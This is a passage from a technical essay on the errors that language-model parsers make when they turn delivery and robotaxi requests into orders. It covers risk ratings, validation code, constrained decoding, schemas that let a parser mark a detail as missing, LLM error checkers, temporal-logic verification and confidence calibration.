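where $\Omega(p,d)$ is the set of routes from $p$ to $d$ that respect the limits, $C$ is the cost of a route and $\xi^*$ is the cheapest one. The station the customer meant doesn't appear in the formula. Changing $d$ from 14 to 15 gives the planner a different set of routes, and it finds the best of those. A better planner would only get the box to node 15 sooner.

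The NELV test shows that a planner does little to stop a wrong order. Yuan and colleagues report that the route planner found a route in all 2,000 missions, because its algorithm returns one whenever a path links the two endpoints. In their published pseudocode, the route planner falls back on a direct route if no candidate meets the limits. The path planner can still flag an airspace violation later, but the system may not refuse a wrong order that breaks some other limit. The relays in LLM-DaaS have a similar effect. Because several drones can share a long trip, they can deliver to a wrong station even when it is beyond the range of any single drone.

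A planner rejects a wrong destination only if that destination happens to be infeasible. In a network of 36 stations, an order from node 7 to node 14 has 34 possible wrong destinations. If a drone carrying 3 kg can reach 30 of them by the deadline, the planner accepts a randomly chosen wrong destination 88% of the time. Companies want drones to be able to fly between their stations, so the planner catches fewer of these errors as the network improves.

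### Rating the errors

Engineers have a standard way to decide which failures to work on first, called failure mode and effects analysis. The US military published an early version in 1949, and makers of cars and aircraft use it widely. A team lists the ways each step can fail, works out what would follow, and rates every failure for severity ($S$), frequency ($F$) and difficulty of detection ($D$), usually from 1 to 10. Traditionally, the team then multiplies the ratings:

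$$\text{risk priority number}=S\times F\times D$$

The ratings below are illustrative, since there seem to be no published data to base real ones on. They apply to ordinary parcels in the service described above. A severity of 10 means someone could die, a frequency of 10 means the error happens constantly, and a detection rating of 10 means almost nobody would catch the error before it did harm.

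| Error | S | F | D | Product | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed record | 2 | 4 | 1 | 8 | Software can't read it, so nothing flies |
| Valid but wrong destination | 5 | 4 | 9 | 180 | A stranger gets the box, and nobody has reason to doubt the order earlier |
| Dropped condition | 4 | 5 | 9 | 180 | The order looks complete without it |
| Weight moderately too low | 8 | 3 | 6 | 144 | The drone takes off and may run out of battery |
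| Wrong half of the day | 3 | 4 | 6 | 72 | The box is late or comes at night |
| Pickup and destination swapped | 3 | 3 | 4 | 36 | The wrong pickup station usually has no box |
| Weight too high | 2 | 3 | 5 | 30 | The company wastes a large drone |
| Weight far too low | 6 | 2 | 2 | 24 | The loader notices, or the drone can't take off |

The ranking depends largely on how hard each error is to detect. A misdelivered parcel is a moderate nuisance, but it ties for first because the only people who can recognise the error usually get the information too late.

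The exact products aren't very reliable. The ratings are ranks, so a failure with severity 8 isn't measurably twice as bad as one with severity 4. If wrong destinations had a frequency of 3 instead of 4, their product would be 135, below that of moderately wrong weights. In 2019, the American and German car industries published a joint handbook that replaced the product with a table of priorities in which severity counts most. Under that table, the moderately wrong weight would probably come first, because it is the error here most likely to bring an aircraft down on someone.

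Malformed records rank last under almost any frequency rating. Even a rating of 10 would give them a product of 20, still the lowest in the table. But this ranking depends on their low severity and detection ratings, which would be wrong for some services.

### Malformed orders and plausible ones

Suppose a parser returns a readable record 99.9% of the time and the right destination 99% of the time. In 10,000 orders, it produces 10 unreadable records and about 100 wrong destinations. If an automatic retry costs the company 10 cents and a misdelivery costs $40 in refunds and staff time, the unreadable records cost $1 and the wrong destinations cost $4,000. These prices are invented, but one misdelivery costs as much as 400 retries, so wrong destinations would still cost more in total even if the prices changed a lot.

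The gap in frequency between plausible wrong values and malformed output is smaller for weak parsers. In the NELV test, Phi-4-mini-instruct returned an invalid record 9.9% of the time and got 19.3% of locations wrong. Some of those locations were probably missing or in unreadable records, so plausible wrong values may have been no more common than malformed output. The plausible wrong values would still have done more harm, because a delivery service could have retried requests that produced malformed output.

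Software can also turn a malformed record into a plausible one. JavaScript's Number function, for example, converts an empty string to 0. If the parser leaves the weight blank and a program converts the field this way, the planner receives a weight of 0 for the box. Unless a later check requires a positive weight, the order goes through, whereas the blank field would have stopped it.

Instructions to the parser can have the same effect. The NELV prompt for short patrols requires a valid record every time, without "explanation, or error messages". This makes sense if a program must always be able to read the output, but it leaves the parser no way to report that it couldn't tell which place the pilot meant, so it has to put something in the field. High validity can therefore come partly from suppressing the failures that would have been easiest to catch.

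Two crashes during Amazon's drone tests show what a plausible wrong value can do, although the value came from a sensor rather than a parser. According to DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025), lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, mistook rain for the ground in Oregon in December 2024. The drones shut down their propellers more than 200 feet (61 metres) up and fell. Federal investigators found that a software update had made the sensors more susceptible to rain. Every flight normally ends with a reading that the ground is directly below, and stopping the propellers is the right response once a drone has landed. If the sensors had returned an obvious error instead, the software could at least have treated it as one.

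### Parcels, medicines, passengers and emergencies

The severity ratings depend on what the vehicle carries. If a bottle of shampoo goes to the wrong house, a refund and a second delivery fix most of the problem.

Amazon has begun to deliver prescription medicines by drone, according to Air Freight News. A medicine delivered to the wrong address can harm both the patient who doesn't get it and whoever opens the package instead. The label may also tell a neighbour what the patient is being treated for. The severity of the same error depends heavily on the drug. If a parser confuses 5 am with 5 pm, a package can arrive twelve hours late. Even a day's delay hardly matters for hay fever tablets, but twelve hours could be dangerous for someone who has run out of insulin.

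Unlike a package delivery, a robotaxi ride has a passenger who can notice a wrong trip. Motor1 describes a man who booked a Waymo for a ride home from the airport that normally takes 10 minutes. After he pressed start, the car showed 45 minutes to the drop-off. It headed towards his house, then made a U-turn and drove away from it for about 15 minutes while he contacted support. He says the app had shown no estimated time before the ride, so he saw the 45-minute estimate only once he was in the car.

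A passenger who notices the problem can't always stop the car. *Waymo detour leaves SF tourist temporarily stuck inside garage with other robotaxis* (Johns, 2025) reports that a car took a man bound for a San Francisco conference into a parking garage with no staff in sight. In Fox Business' *Passenger in Waymo self-driving car gets stuck circling parking lot*, a man on his way to a flight told a support agent that he couldn't get out. The agent's team stopped the circling, and Waymo put the delay at just over five minutes. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Malfunction Causes Passenger Distress in Santa Monica* (2026) describes a worse outcome in August 2026, when passengers got out in the street after a Waymo took a wrong route that they couldn't override. That summary is AI-generated, so its details need some caution. None of these accounts attributes the problem to a language model.

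Passengers who fall asleep can't notice a wrong destination, and Carlson and Lung (2026) describe riders who doze off on the way home in *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls*. Wrong directions can also kill drivers who are awake. According to Gizmodo, three men in India died in 2024 when they drove off an unfinished bridge, reportedly after Google Maps gave them wrong directions.

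The destination matters most in an emergency. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Navigates to Safety in a Medical Emergency* describes how a driver in trouble called his son, who remotely changed the car's destination to the nearest hospital. By Tesla's account, doctors confirmed that this probably helped to save the man's life. If the son had typed "nearest hospital" to a parser, it could plausibly have made the very dangerous mistake of choosing a clinic without an emergency department.

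A drone that carries a defibrillator to someone in cardiac arrest has even less room for error. The usual estimate is that the chance of survival falls by 7 to 10% for each minute without chest compressions or a shock. If the patient is at 12 Church Street and the drone lands at the same address in the next town, the delivery has failed completely. A caller who is alone and doing chest compressions can't watch the drone's progress on a map to notice the mistake.

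Malformed orders are no longer harmless in an emergency service, because delay can cause harm. An automatic retry takes about a second, which is tolerable, but waiting for a dispatcher to retype the record could take a minute or more. On the illustrative scale, the severity of a malformed record might rise from 2 to 7 and that of a wrong destination from 5 to 10. With the other ratings unchanged, the product of the ratings would be 28 for the malformed record and 360 for the wrong destination. Plausible wrong values remain the bigger problem, but the service would also need a fast fallback for orders it can't read.

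### The public record

There appears to be no public report of a drone delivery or driverless trip that went to the wrong place because of a language model. The closest cases come from reviews of the Rabbit R1, a handheld assistant from 2024 that could order human-driven Ubers from spoken requests. In Gizmodo's review, the pickup and drop-off were both completely wrong on the first attempt and right on the second. In ZDNET's *I tested the AI gadget that got the internet buzzing*, the device placed the tester at a bakery a few blocks away. He gave a different pickup address by voice, but the order never changed, so he opened the Uber app on his phone.

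Even these errors may have had little to do with language. The R1 also gave the Gizmodo reviewer, who was in Manhattan, the weather for Anaheim, California, so its location service probably caused at least some of the wrong pickups. Both reviewers could see the mistake, and a person would have been driving.

The Teslarati article *Tesla's Navigation Nightmare* describes a milder case. A driver asks Tesla's Grok to take him home by a particular route, and Grok adds a waypoint so that the car will leave the highway at the right exit. When he deletes the waypoint, the car takes a longer way home. Grok seems to have interpreted the request correctly, but the order format apparently allowed it to express a preferred route only as an extra stop. The driver was at the wheel and lost a few minutes.

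The lack of public cases is weak evidence that such errors are rare. Few services let a language model fill in the destination without a person checking the result, and official records would miss most misdeliveries. In November 2025, an Amazon drone in Texas caught a propeller in a utility line while climbing from a customer's yard, and its motors shut down. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, did not open an investigation. A box that lands undamaged at the wrong house is even less likely to be officially investigated, and the company would have to examine its own logs to find out whether the parser was responsible.

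The documented failures of delivery drones are physical, and nobody has attributed them to a language model. *Amazon Delivery Drone Drops Package Directly Into Customer's Swimming Pool* (Landymore, August 2026) describes a drone in Texas that found the right customer but released her parcel over the water. In May, another drone had dropped a package at the edge of a pond. Both incidents show that a delivery to the correct address can still miss by several metres.

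A drone can also crash after it has carried out an order correctly. On 20 November 2026, an Amazon drone came down on a garage roof in Huntington Woods, Michigan. It had already delivered a bottle of shampoo (Jackson, 2026, *Amazon delivery drone slams into Michigan roof*). The drone had hit power lines (Betz, 2026, *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*), but no one on the ground was hurt (Carmody, 2026, *Drone crash-lands on Metro Detroit rooftop; federal regulators gathering information*). The Federal Aviation Administration and the NTSB are both investigating (Aviation Week, *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*).

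Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* describes two collisions in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025. Workers erected a mobile crane between 7:30 and 8:00 in the morning, and a delivery drone hit it at 9:49. The operator stopped work and was looking into the strike when a second drone hit the same crane at about 9:58, according to the NTSB (2025). The first collision did not lead to anything that kept the second drone away. A parser that misreads a common phrase could repeat its error in the same way, and much faster, because the first sign of trouble would be a customer wondering why a box was late.

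## Checking an order with ordinary code

Ordinary code can check an order against the schema, the company's records and the abilities of its drones before the order reaches the planner. These deterministic checks take milliseconds and cost almost nothing to run. They can reject an order only if it breaks a rule, so a developer needs to know which errors do that.

### Six layers of checks

For the 3 kg box, the checks might look like this in simplified code:

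```
schema = { pickup_node: whole number, destination_node: whole number,
           payload_kg: number, latest_arrival: time }         # 1 schema and types

order = parser(message, output_must_fit = schema)             # 2 constrained output
if order does not fit schema: try once more, then call an employee

a = station_list.find(pickup_node)                            # 3 lookup
b = station_list.find(destination_node)
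if a or b is unknown or closed: ask the customer

if payload_kg <= 0 or payload_kg > 10: ask the customer       # 4 range

if a = b: ask the customer                                    # 5 agreement

for each free drone:                                          # 6 feasibility
    if max_load >= payload_kg
       and energy for the whole trip <= 80% of battery
       and arrival_time(b) <= latest_arrival:
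           pass the order to the planner and stop
tell the customer that no drone can do this
```

| Layer | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Schema and types | A missing destination, or "three" where the planner needs a number | Any whole number in the station fields |
| Constrained output | The same errors, before the parser can make them | The same wrong values |
| Lookup | Station 41, or a station that has closed | Station 4 or 15 instead of 14 |
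| Range | A weight of 0, −3 or 300 kg | 3 kg instead of 8 kg |
| Agreement between fields | The same station for pickup and destination | The two stations swapped |
| Feasibility | A box too heavy for any free drone, or a deadline that has passed | A wrong order that a drone can carry out |

The feasibility check calculates when the box would arrive. Suppose the order comes in at 16:30, the nearest free drone is 6 km from node 7, node 14 is another 12 km away, and the drone flies at 15 metres per second. The drone needs 6 minutes 40 seconds to reach the box and 13 minutes 20 seconds to deliver it. With five minutes for loading, the box arrives at 16:55 and the order passes. If the order came in at 16:40, the box would arrive at 17:05 and the order would fail.

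This check can reject an error that makes the delivery look too hard, but not one that makes it look easier, such as a lighter box, a later deadline or a nearer station.

Code can catch more errors if it has information that didn't come from the customer's message. If node 7 has a scale and the box weighs 7.9 kg, an order for 3 kg is clearly wrong, although it passes all six layers. Customers round their weights, so the code might allow a difference of half a kilogram. A scanner at the loading station can compare the destination in the order with the label on the box, provided that the label didn't come from the same order. Station codes with a check digit let the lookup layer catch most typing errors.

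The developer also has to decide what happens after a failed check. If the record is malformed, it's reasonable to run the parser again. But if the software sends back the message "station 41 does not exist" and asks for a new record, the model can pass the check by writing 4, 14 or 31, which replaces an error the lookup had caught with a plausible wrong value. For anything other than a formatting problem, it's safer to ask the customer.

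### Constraining the output to the schema

The second layer, which developers call constrained decoding, acts while the parser is generating its output. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a record that fits the schema. It sets the probability of all others to zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to 1. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* promises that the model won't omit a required field or return a value outside a list of allowed ones.

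Suppose the parser gives the destination 14 a probability of 0.90, 4 a probability of 0.05 and the word "fourteen" a probability of 0.05. The schema requires a whole number, so the software removes the word. The probability of 14 rises to 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947, and that of 4 rises to about 0.053. The constraint therefore raises the probability of 4, which is plausible but wrong, along with that of the right answer.

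Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove a general version of this. If $P(Y^*)$ is the probability that the model writes the correct answer without constraints, then with them it is

$$P_C(Y^*)=\frac{P(Y^*)}{Z^*}$$

where $Z^*$ is found by taking, at each step of the correct answer, the share of probability that falls on permitted tokens, and multiplying these shares together. $Z^*$ can't exceed 1, so the constraint can't make the correct answer less likely. The proof assumes that the prompt, the expected format and any prior reasoning stay the same, and that the schema permits the correct answer.

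That last condition can easily fail in a delivery network. If station 37 opened yesterday and the schema still lists only 36 stations, the parser has to choose a wrong station or, if the schema allows it, none. Without the constraint, it could have written 37, and a lookup in an up-to-date list would have accepted it.

In experiments with open models, Nguyen and colleagues found that constraining the answer itself helped more than constraining only its format, with gains of up to 17.4%. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names, and the schema allowed only four-letter answers. Most of the tasks were puzzles or mathematics, so the size of the gain may not carry over to delivery orders.

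Other studies have found that enforcing a schema makes answers worse. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measures the effect of asking for JSON, the bracketed text format used for the 3 kg order, separately from the effect of enforcing it. Asking for JSON had effects ranging from a 3.4 percentage point drop in accuracy to a 5.7 point gain. Enforcing it, with the same task and schema, then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 points for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

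*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports an even larger loss on a task that resembles order parsing. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid whether the prompt merely described the format or the software enforced the schema, but enforcement reduced the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. In 102 of the 104 entries that were wrong under enforcement, the only error was the meeting's length. One 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute one. The equivalent error in a delivery order would be a wrong weight that passes the range check.

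This result is hard to reconcile with the proof. The unconstrained entries already fitted the schema, so the constraint should have had almost nothing to remove. One of the proof's conditions probably wasn't met. For instance, the two versions may have had different prompts, or the enforced schema may have required a field order or spacing that the model wouldn't have used without the constraint. A developer could make the same mistake without noticing, because validity was 100% in both versions.

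A model that has to work out an answer may do better if it writes freely first. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), the accuracy of a model with 1 billion parameters on school mathematics problems rose from 15.24% to 39.0% when it wrote an unconstrained draft and then a constrained answer based on it. Ray also recommends applying the constraint only after the model has solved the task. A parser that copies "3 kg" and "node 14" has little to work out, so constraints should reduce its accuracy less. This is another reason to leave unit conversions and dates to code.

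In a trial on meeting transcripts, Singh and colleagues found that asking the provider to enforce the schema changed the accuracy of values only slightly for larger commercial models. It had a larger effect on the share of valid records, which rose from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. Singh and colleagues don't explain the fall, but one possible cause is that some records hit a length limit and broke off halfway. The developer should therefore check every record against the schema when it arrives, even if the provider promises that it will fit.

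In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks each. Without constraints, between 78.6% and 100% of their outputs fitted the schema, and with constraints all of them did. Constraints also corrected values of the wrong type, such as a price written as "$4.98" where the schema required a number. But they didn't prevent omissions. When a task called for both a web search and an e-mail, the smallest model always left out the e-mail. The schema required at least one action, so a record with only the search was valid. An order such as "take this box to node 14 and bring the empty one back" could lose the return trip in the same way.

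### How a schema can create errors

When a schema requires every field, the parser can't leave any out. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in *API rejects valid JSON schema*, a thread on the company's developer forum, all fields must be required and the model returns a value for each. To make a field optional, the developer has to allow the value null, which stands for "nothing". A developer who overlooks this gets a weight for every box, including boxes whose weight the customer never mentioned.

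*PhantomFill* (2026) tested what models do with a required field when the input contains no answer. All nine open models and GPT-5.5 invented a value every time. When the field allowed an answer such as "unknown", the nine open models still invented values in 60 to 100% of trials, and Claude Sonnet did so in 90%. The most dangerous design was a required choice from a fixed list with no "unknown" option, such as a field that only accepts one of 36 stations. Models may guess more readily at some of the test fields, such as the sentiment of a text, than at a parcel's weight, so the rates for delivery orders could be much lower.

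Instructions, like a schema, can hide where a value came from. NELV's short-range patrol prompt tells the model to keep the previous number of drones if the pilot gives none, or to use 1 if there is no previous number. More generally, the model must keep all earlier values unless the pilot explicitly changes them, and it must not return an error message. A record with a 1 therefore looks the same whether the pilot just asked for one drone, asked for one several messages ago, or never mentioned a number.

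Yuan and colleagues have a good reason to keep earlier values, because their pilots refine a mission over several messages and can press a reset button to start a new one. But if a pilot forgets to press it, the last patrol's setting of five drones could carry over to the next. In a delivery service, a customer who has just ordered the 3 kg delivery might add "and another one from node 7 to node 20". NELV's rule would give the second box the same 3 kg weight and 5 pm deadline, whether or not the customer meant that.

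Some defaults are much safer than others:

| Missing detail | Harmful default | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0 or 1 kg, which may put a heavy box on a small drone | The heaviest box the service accepts, until a scale gives the real weight |
| Destination | The last destination, which may be the wrong one | No default; ask the customer |
| Deadline | Midnight, which may be too late | As soon as possible, if someone can receive the box |
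| Number of drones on a patrol | The number from the last mission | One, with a label that marks it as a default |

A default is acceptable if a wrong one does little harm. Defaulting to a large drone wastes some money when the box is light, but no default destination is safe.

### A schema that allows "missing"

A better schema lets the parser mark a detail as missing and makes it copy the words from which each value came. Suppose the customer writes "Pick up the 3 kg box at node 7 and bring it to node 14", with no deadline. The order could then be:

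```
{
  "pickup_node":      {"status": "stated",  "value": 7,    "source": "node 7"},
  "destination_node": {"status": "stated",  "value": 14,   "source": "node 14"},
  "payload_kg":       {"status": "stated",  "value": 3,    "source": "3 kg"},
  "latest_arrival":   {"status": "missing", "value": null, "source": null}
}
```

Ordinary code can now run tests that the original order didn't allow:

1. If the status is "stated", the source must appear word for word in the customer's message.
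2. Code extracts the number from the source and compares it with the value.
3. No two fields may use the same words, unless the customer clearly meant them for both.
4. If the status is "missing", the value must be null. The system then asks the customer or fills in a documented default and changes the status to "default".

These tests catch some plausible wrong values. Suppose the message says "node 14" and the parser writes 4. If it copies "node 14" as the source, the numbers don't match, and if it gives "node 4", those words aren't in the message. The code has to compare whole words, though, because a source of "4" would otherwise match part of "14". If the parser invents a deadline, it also has to invent source words, and the first test fails. This matters because, according to *PhantomFill*, many models still guess when they are only given a "missing" option.

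The tests miss a swapped pickup and destination, because both have genuine sources in the message. They also miss a weight copied from the wrong part of the message, such as 3 kg from "last week's box was 3 kg, this one is much heavier". The code needs extra rules to convert phrases such as "a dozen" or "half a kilo" into numbers. There seem to be no published measurements of how many errors such a schema catches in delivery orders.

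Values from an earlier message can have their own status, such as "inherited", with that message listed as the source. The second box's weight of 3 kg would then be marked as inherited, and the software could ask about it instead of treating it as a fact.

### Models as error checkers in routing problems

A developer could ask a second language model to find mistakes in the order. *Self-Guided LLM Reasoning for Error Diagnosis in Vehicle Routing Problems* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works on the data that planners use. A vehicle routing problem lists a depot, customers with their coordinates and demands, and the limits on the routes.

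They took correct problems from a public collection and added errors. Each variant of the problem had 20 examples with 50 locations, and they put up to 200 errors into each set of 20. Some were format errors, such as a missing value, a negative demand or a duplicate location. Others broke a limit, for example a customer's demand that was larger than the vehicle's capacity. To make the errors easy to attribute, they allowed only one per location. The main model was GPT-4.1, and these are its detection rates without help across seven simple variants:

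| Kind of error | Errors found (%) |
|---|---|
| Format | 90.3–98.9 |
| Vehicle capacity | 83.0–92.4 |
| Backhaul (goods collected on the way back) | 61.2–64.3 |
| Distance limit | 0 |
| Time window | 0 |

The model could find a capacity error by comparing two numbers in the file, but finding a time-window error required a calculation. Zhang and colleagues created each time-window error by setting the window to open at 0.7 and close at 0.9 times the travel distance from the depot, so that no vehicle could arrive in time. If the depot is at (0, 0) and the customer at (30, 40), the distance is $\sqrt{30^2+40^2}=50$ and the window runs from 35 to 45. To find these errors, the model had to calculate the distance for each customer and compare it with the window, which it apparently didn't do.

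GPT-4.1 then wrote a program to do the checking. It first listed the problem's constraints and planned one function for each check. The software ran the program and returned any crash messages so that the model could fix the code. Finally, the model used the program's output to write a report on the errors.

| Measure | Time windows, model alone | Time windows, with code | Distance limits, model alone | Distance limits, with code |
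|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors found (%) | 66.5 | 95.0 | 59.5 | 100 |
| Problems with every error found (%) | 10 | 90 | 5 | 100 |
| False alarms on correct problems | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Errors found when a location can have several (%) | 60.5 | 89.0 | 58.0 | 87.0 |

Across all seven simple variants, the model raised 31 false alarms on correct problems without code and none with it. Of the 31, 24 were in the two variants with backhauls. Three of the 31 concerned time windows, and the unaided model found none of the real time-window errors, so every time-window warning it gave an employee would have been false.

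Asking the model to reason step by step raised overall detection in the time-window variant only from 66.5% to 69.0%, and five rounds of finding and repairing errors raised it only to 72.5%. Claude Opus 4 detected 68.5% unaided. All the models in the study are fairly old, and a current one might well calculate the distances without being told to. But a few lines of code can reliably do the same calculation every time with very little computing power.

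Zhang and colleagues let the model write the code because routing problems come in many formats, and a single program for all of them is hard to write. A delivery company has only one format, so a developer can write and test the checks once and reuse them. That should also be more reliable. The model's code still missed 5% of the errors in the time-window variant, whereas a correct program that calculates every distance would catch every window of this kind. A model could write the first draft for the developer to review.

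The high detection rates apply only to errors that break a rule, so even a rate of 100% wouldn't mean that the orders matched what customers wanted.

The system also repairs the problems it finds, which would be dangerous in a delivery service. In a sample report, three customers' demands exceed the vehicle's capacity of 100, and the model's repaired file lists them as 40, 35 and 30. It also replaces an invalid depot number with an existing location. The file is now consistent, but nothing in it shows that the new numbers are correct. If a customer's box is too heavy for the drone, entering a smaller weight makes the order look feasible, but the drone still can't carry the box. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that another program could solve the repaired problems, which shows only that routes exist.

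### Checking a plan against a logical specification

The six layers and the source tests cover most of what code can check in a delivery from one station to another. A mission with several stops and conditions also has a sequence, which code can check only against a precise statement of the right sequence. In *As You Wish*, Zuzuárregui and Carpin of the University of California, Merced, had a language model write that statement for a farm robot.

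They used linear temporal logic, a notation for what must be true at different points in a sequence. For example, if a vehicle has to collect a key from node 3 before it goes to node 14, the rule is

$$(\neg\,\text{at}_{14}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{at}_{3})\wedge\mathbf{F}\,\text{at}_{14}$$

The symbol $\neg$ means "not", $\mathbf{U}$ means "until", $\wedge$ means "and", and $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some point". The vehicle must not be at node 14 until it has been at node 3, and it must reach node 14 at some point.

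The method works as follows:

1. Claude Sonnet 4 turns the user's request into a mission plan.
2. Separately, Claude Sonnet 4 turns the same request into a temporal-logic formula. The two processes share only the number of tasks each has found.
3. A program called Spot generates examples of missions that satisfy the formula.
4. GPT-5 compares these examples with the request. If they don't match, the formula goes back for another attempt.
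5. A verifier called SPIN explores every path through the plan, including each branch of an "if", and checks it against the formula. If any path breaks the formula, the plan goes back for another attempt.

The researchers ran 14 missions five times each and allowed up to ten retries per mission. A run counted as a success if the models agreed, the plan passed verification and the result matched what the user wanted.

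| Kind of request | Successful runs | Conflicts found | Conflicts resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, such as "less than 30°C" | 24 of 25 | 6 | 5 |
| Implicit, such as "low" | 19 of 25 | 10 | 5 |
| From farmers | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

Overall, 63 of 70 runs succeeded. In some of the ten resolved conflicts, the formula may have been at fault instead of the plan, so the method may have prevented fewer than ten wrong missions. The paper doesn't compare these results with the same missions run without verification. The farmers' requests were a fairly easy test of the logic because they contained no "if" conditions and the researchers selected them from about 50 to suit the robot.

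When the plan and the formula disagree, the software can't determine which is wrong. Zuzuárregui and Carpin assume that the formula is wrong in early disagreements, and that the plan is wrong if it fails verification after GPT-5 has approved the formula. So if GPT-5 approves a bad formula, the system rewrites a correct plan until it matches that formula.

A worse problem arises when the plan and the formula contain the same misreading of the request. The same model writes both from the same sentence, and the verifier never receives that sentence, so it can't catch the error. If the user writes "by 5", meaning 5 pm, and the model takes it to mean 5 am both times, the plan satisfies the formula. Using GPT-5 as the judge helps, since a model from another company may make different mistakes, but an ambiguous sentence can mislead both models.

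Suppose each process misreads 2% of requests. If the misreadings are independent, both processes go wrong on 4 requests in 10,000, and even then they may disagree, which would expose the error. If half of the misreadings come from wording that misleads both in the same way, about 100 wrong missions in 10,000 pass verification. Repeated sampling from one model has the same weakness.

Comparing the plan with the formula could not have revealed one error in the farm trials. A farmer asked for a 300-foot row of beans in a field that measured only about 285 by 275 feet. The models had the field's dimensions, yet a mission with a 300-foot row, apparently the same one, succeeded in all five runs. In a real field, the robot would have driven past the edge. A geofence might have stopped it there, but a range check comparing the row's length with the field's would have rejected the request before the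 robot moved.

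## Detecting uncertainty and asking the user

Ordinary code can reject an order that breaks a rule, but an order for the wrong station usually breaks none. To catch such errors, a developer can add a check that looks for signs of uncertainty in the parser and asks the customer a question when it finds them. Most customers are then not asked anything, but the check works only if wrong orders show more signs of uncertainty than right ones.

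### Where doubt can show

Suppose a customer writes "Take the 3 kg box from node 7 to the hospital". The network has two hospital stations, node 14 at the City Hospital and node 22 at the Children's Hospital, and the parser returns 14.

| Sign | What the developer might see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 14 has a probability of 0.55 and 22 has 0.40 | Many commercial models don't reveal them |
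| Stated confidence | The parser writes 0.9 in a confidence field | The number comes from the same model that may have misread the request |
| Repeated samples | Six of ten runs return 14 and four return 22 | Every run can make the same mistake |
| A different model | It returns 22 | Both models can make the same mistake |
| The order turned back into words | "Deliver to the City Hospital", although the customer never wrote "City" | The comparison can miss a difference or flag a harmless one |

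Turning the order back into words can expose errors that the other four signs miss. If the parser drops "only if it isn't raining", it may do so with high confidence in every run. But a sentence built from the order wouldn't mention rain, and a model that compares the sentence with the request could list the difference. Ordinary code should write the sentence from the order's fields, because a model that still has the customer's message in its input might repeat the customer's words instead of the order's values. In the farm-robot study, GPT-5 similarly compared example missions with the request. Nobody seems to have measured how many wrong delivery orders such a comparison catches.

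### What calibration means

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the share of orders that turn out to be right. Of all orders with a score of 0.9, 90% should be right, and the same should hold for every other score. Here is an invented test of 1,000 orders:

| Confidence score | Orders | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| 0.90 | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| 0.60 | 50 | 25 | 50% |

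This parser is overconfident at every level. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of orders:

$$0.80\times0.04+0.15\times0.10+0.05\times0.10=0.052$$

If the system asks the customer about every order with a score below 0.95, it asks 200 customers and finds 55 of the 95 errors. It misses the other 40, which are among the 800 orders with a score of 0.99. If that score were accurate, only about 8 of those orders would be wrong.

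The developer can correct the scores by replacing 0.99 with 0.95, 0.90 with 0.80 and 0.60 with 0.50. The scores are then perfectly calibrated on this test, but the 40 wrong orders still have the same score as 760 right ones. A parser that gave every order a score of 0.905 would also be calibrated, but its scores would be useless for choosing which customers to ask.

Calibrated scores do let the developer work out when a question is worth its cost. If an order is right with probability $p$, a wrong delivery costs $L$, and a question costs $c$ and always reveals the error, asking pays when

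$$(1-p)\,L>c$$

If a misdelivery costs the invented $40 and a question costs 20 cents, because a few customers give up when they get one, the system should ask whenever the chance of an error is above 0.5%. Even the best group in the table has an error rate of 5%, so the service should ask every customer. At these costs, a confidence score would save questions only if it could pick out a group of orders with an error rate below 0.5%.

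Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared three confidence scores for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. The rank correlation with correct answers, where 1 is a perfect ordering, was 0.31 for agreement between samples, 0.21 for stated confidence, and 0.19 for the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true. The differences between these correlations are well within the margin of error. Combining the three rankings reduced the calibration error to 0.13, compared with 0.30 to 0.39 for the separate scores, but didn't improve the correlation.

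### Why agreement can mislead

Suppose a parser gets 10% of its outputs wrong, and the developer runs every request five times and takes the majority. If each run goes wrong independently, at least three of the five are wrong with probability

$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2+5(0.1)^4(0.9)+(0.1)^5\approx0.0086$$

so voting cuts the error rate from 10% to below 0.9%. But if the parser always misreads the same 10% of requests, the rate stays at 10%.

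Ding's main study shows that a model can often give the same wrong answer when asked a question repeatedly. 53 graduate students collected 265,000 answers from three GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On the science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1 mini's samples agreed less often, but it was slightly more accurate. In a smaller test of Claude models, answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong 20% of the time for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Opus 4.7.

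Experts wrote these questions to be hard, and a delivery message is far easier, so the error rates don't apply to delivery messages. Some of the agreement came from the multiple-choice format. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and the majority answer had the same content each time in only 35% of cases. But the study shows that a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

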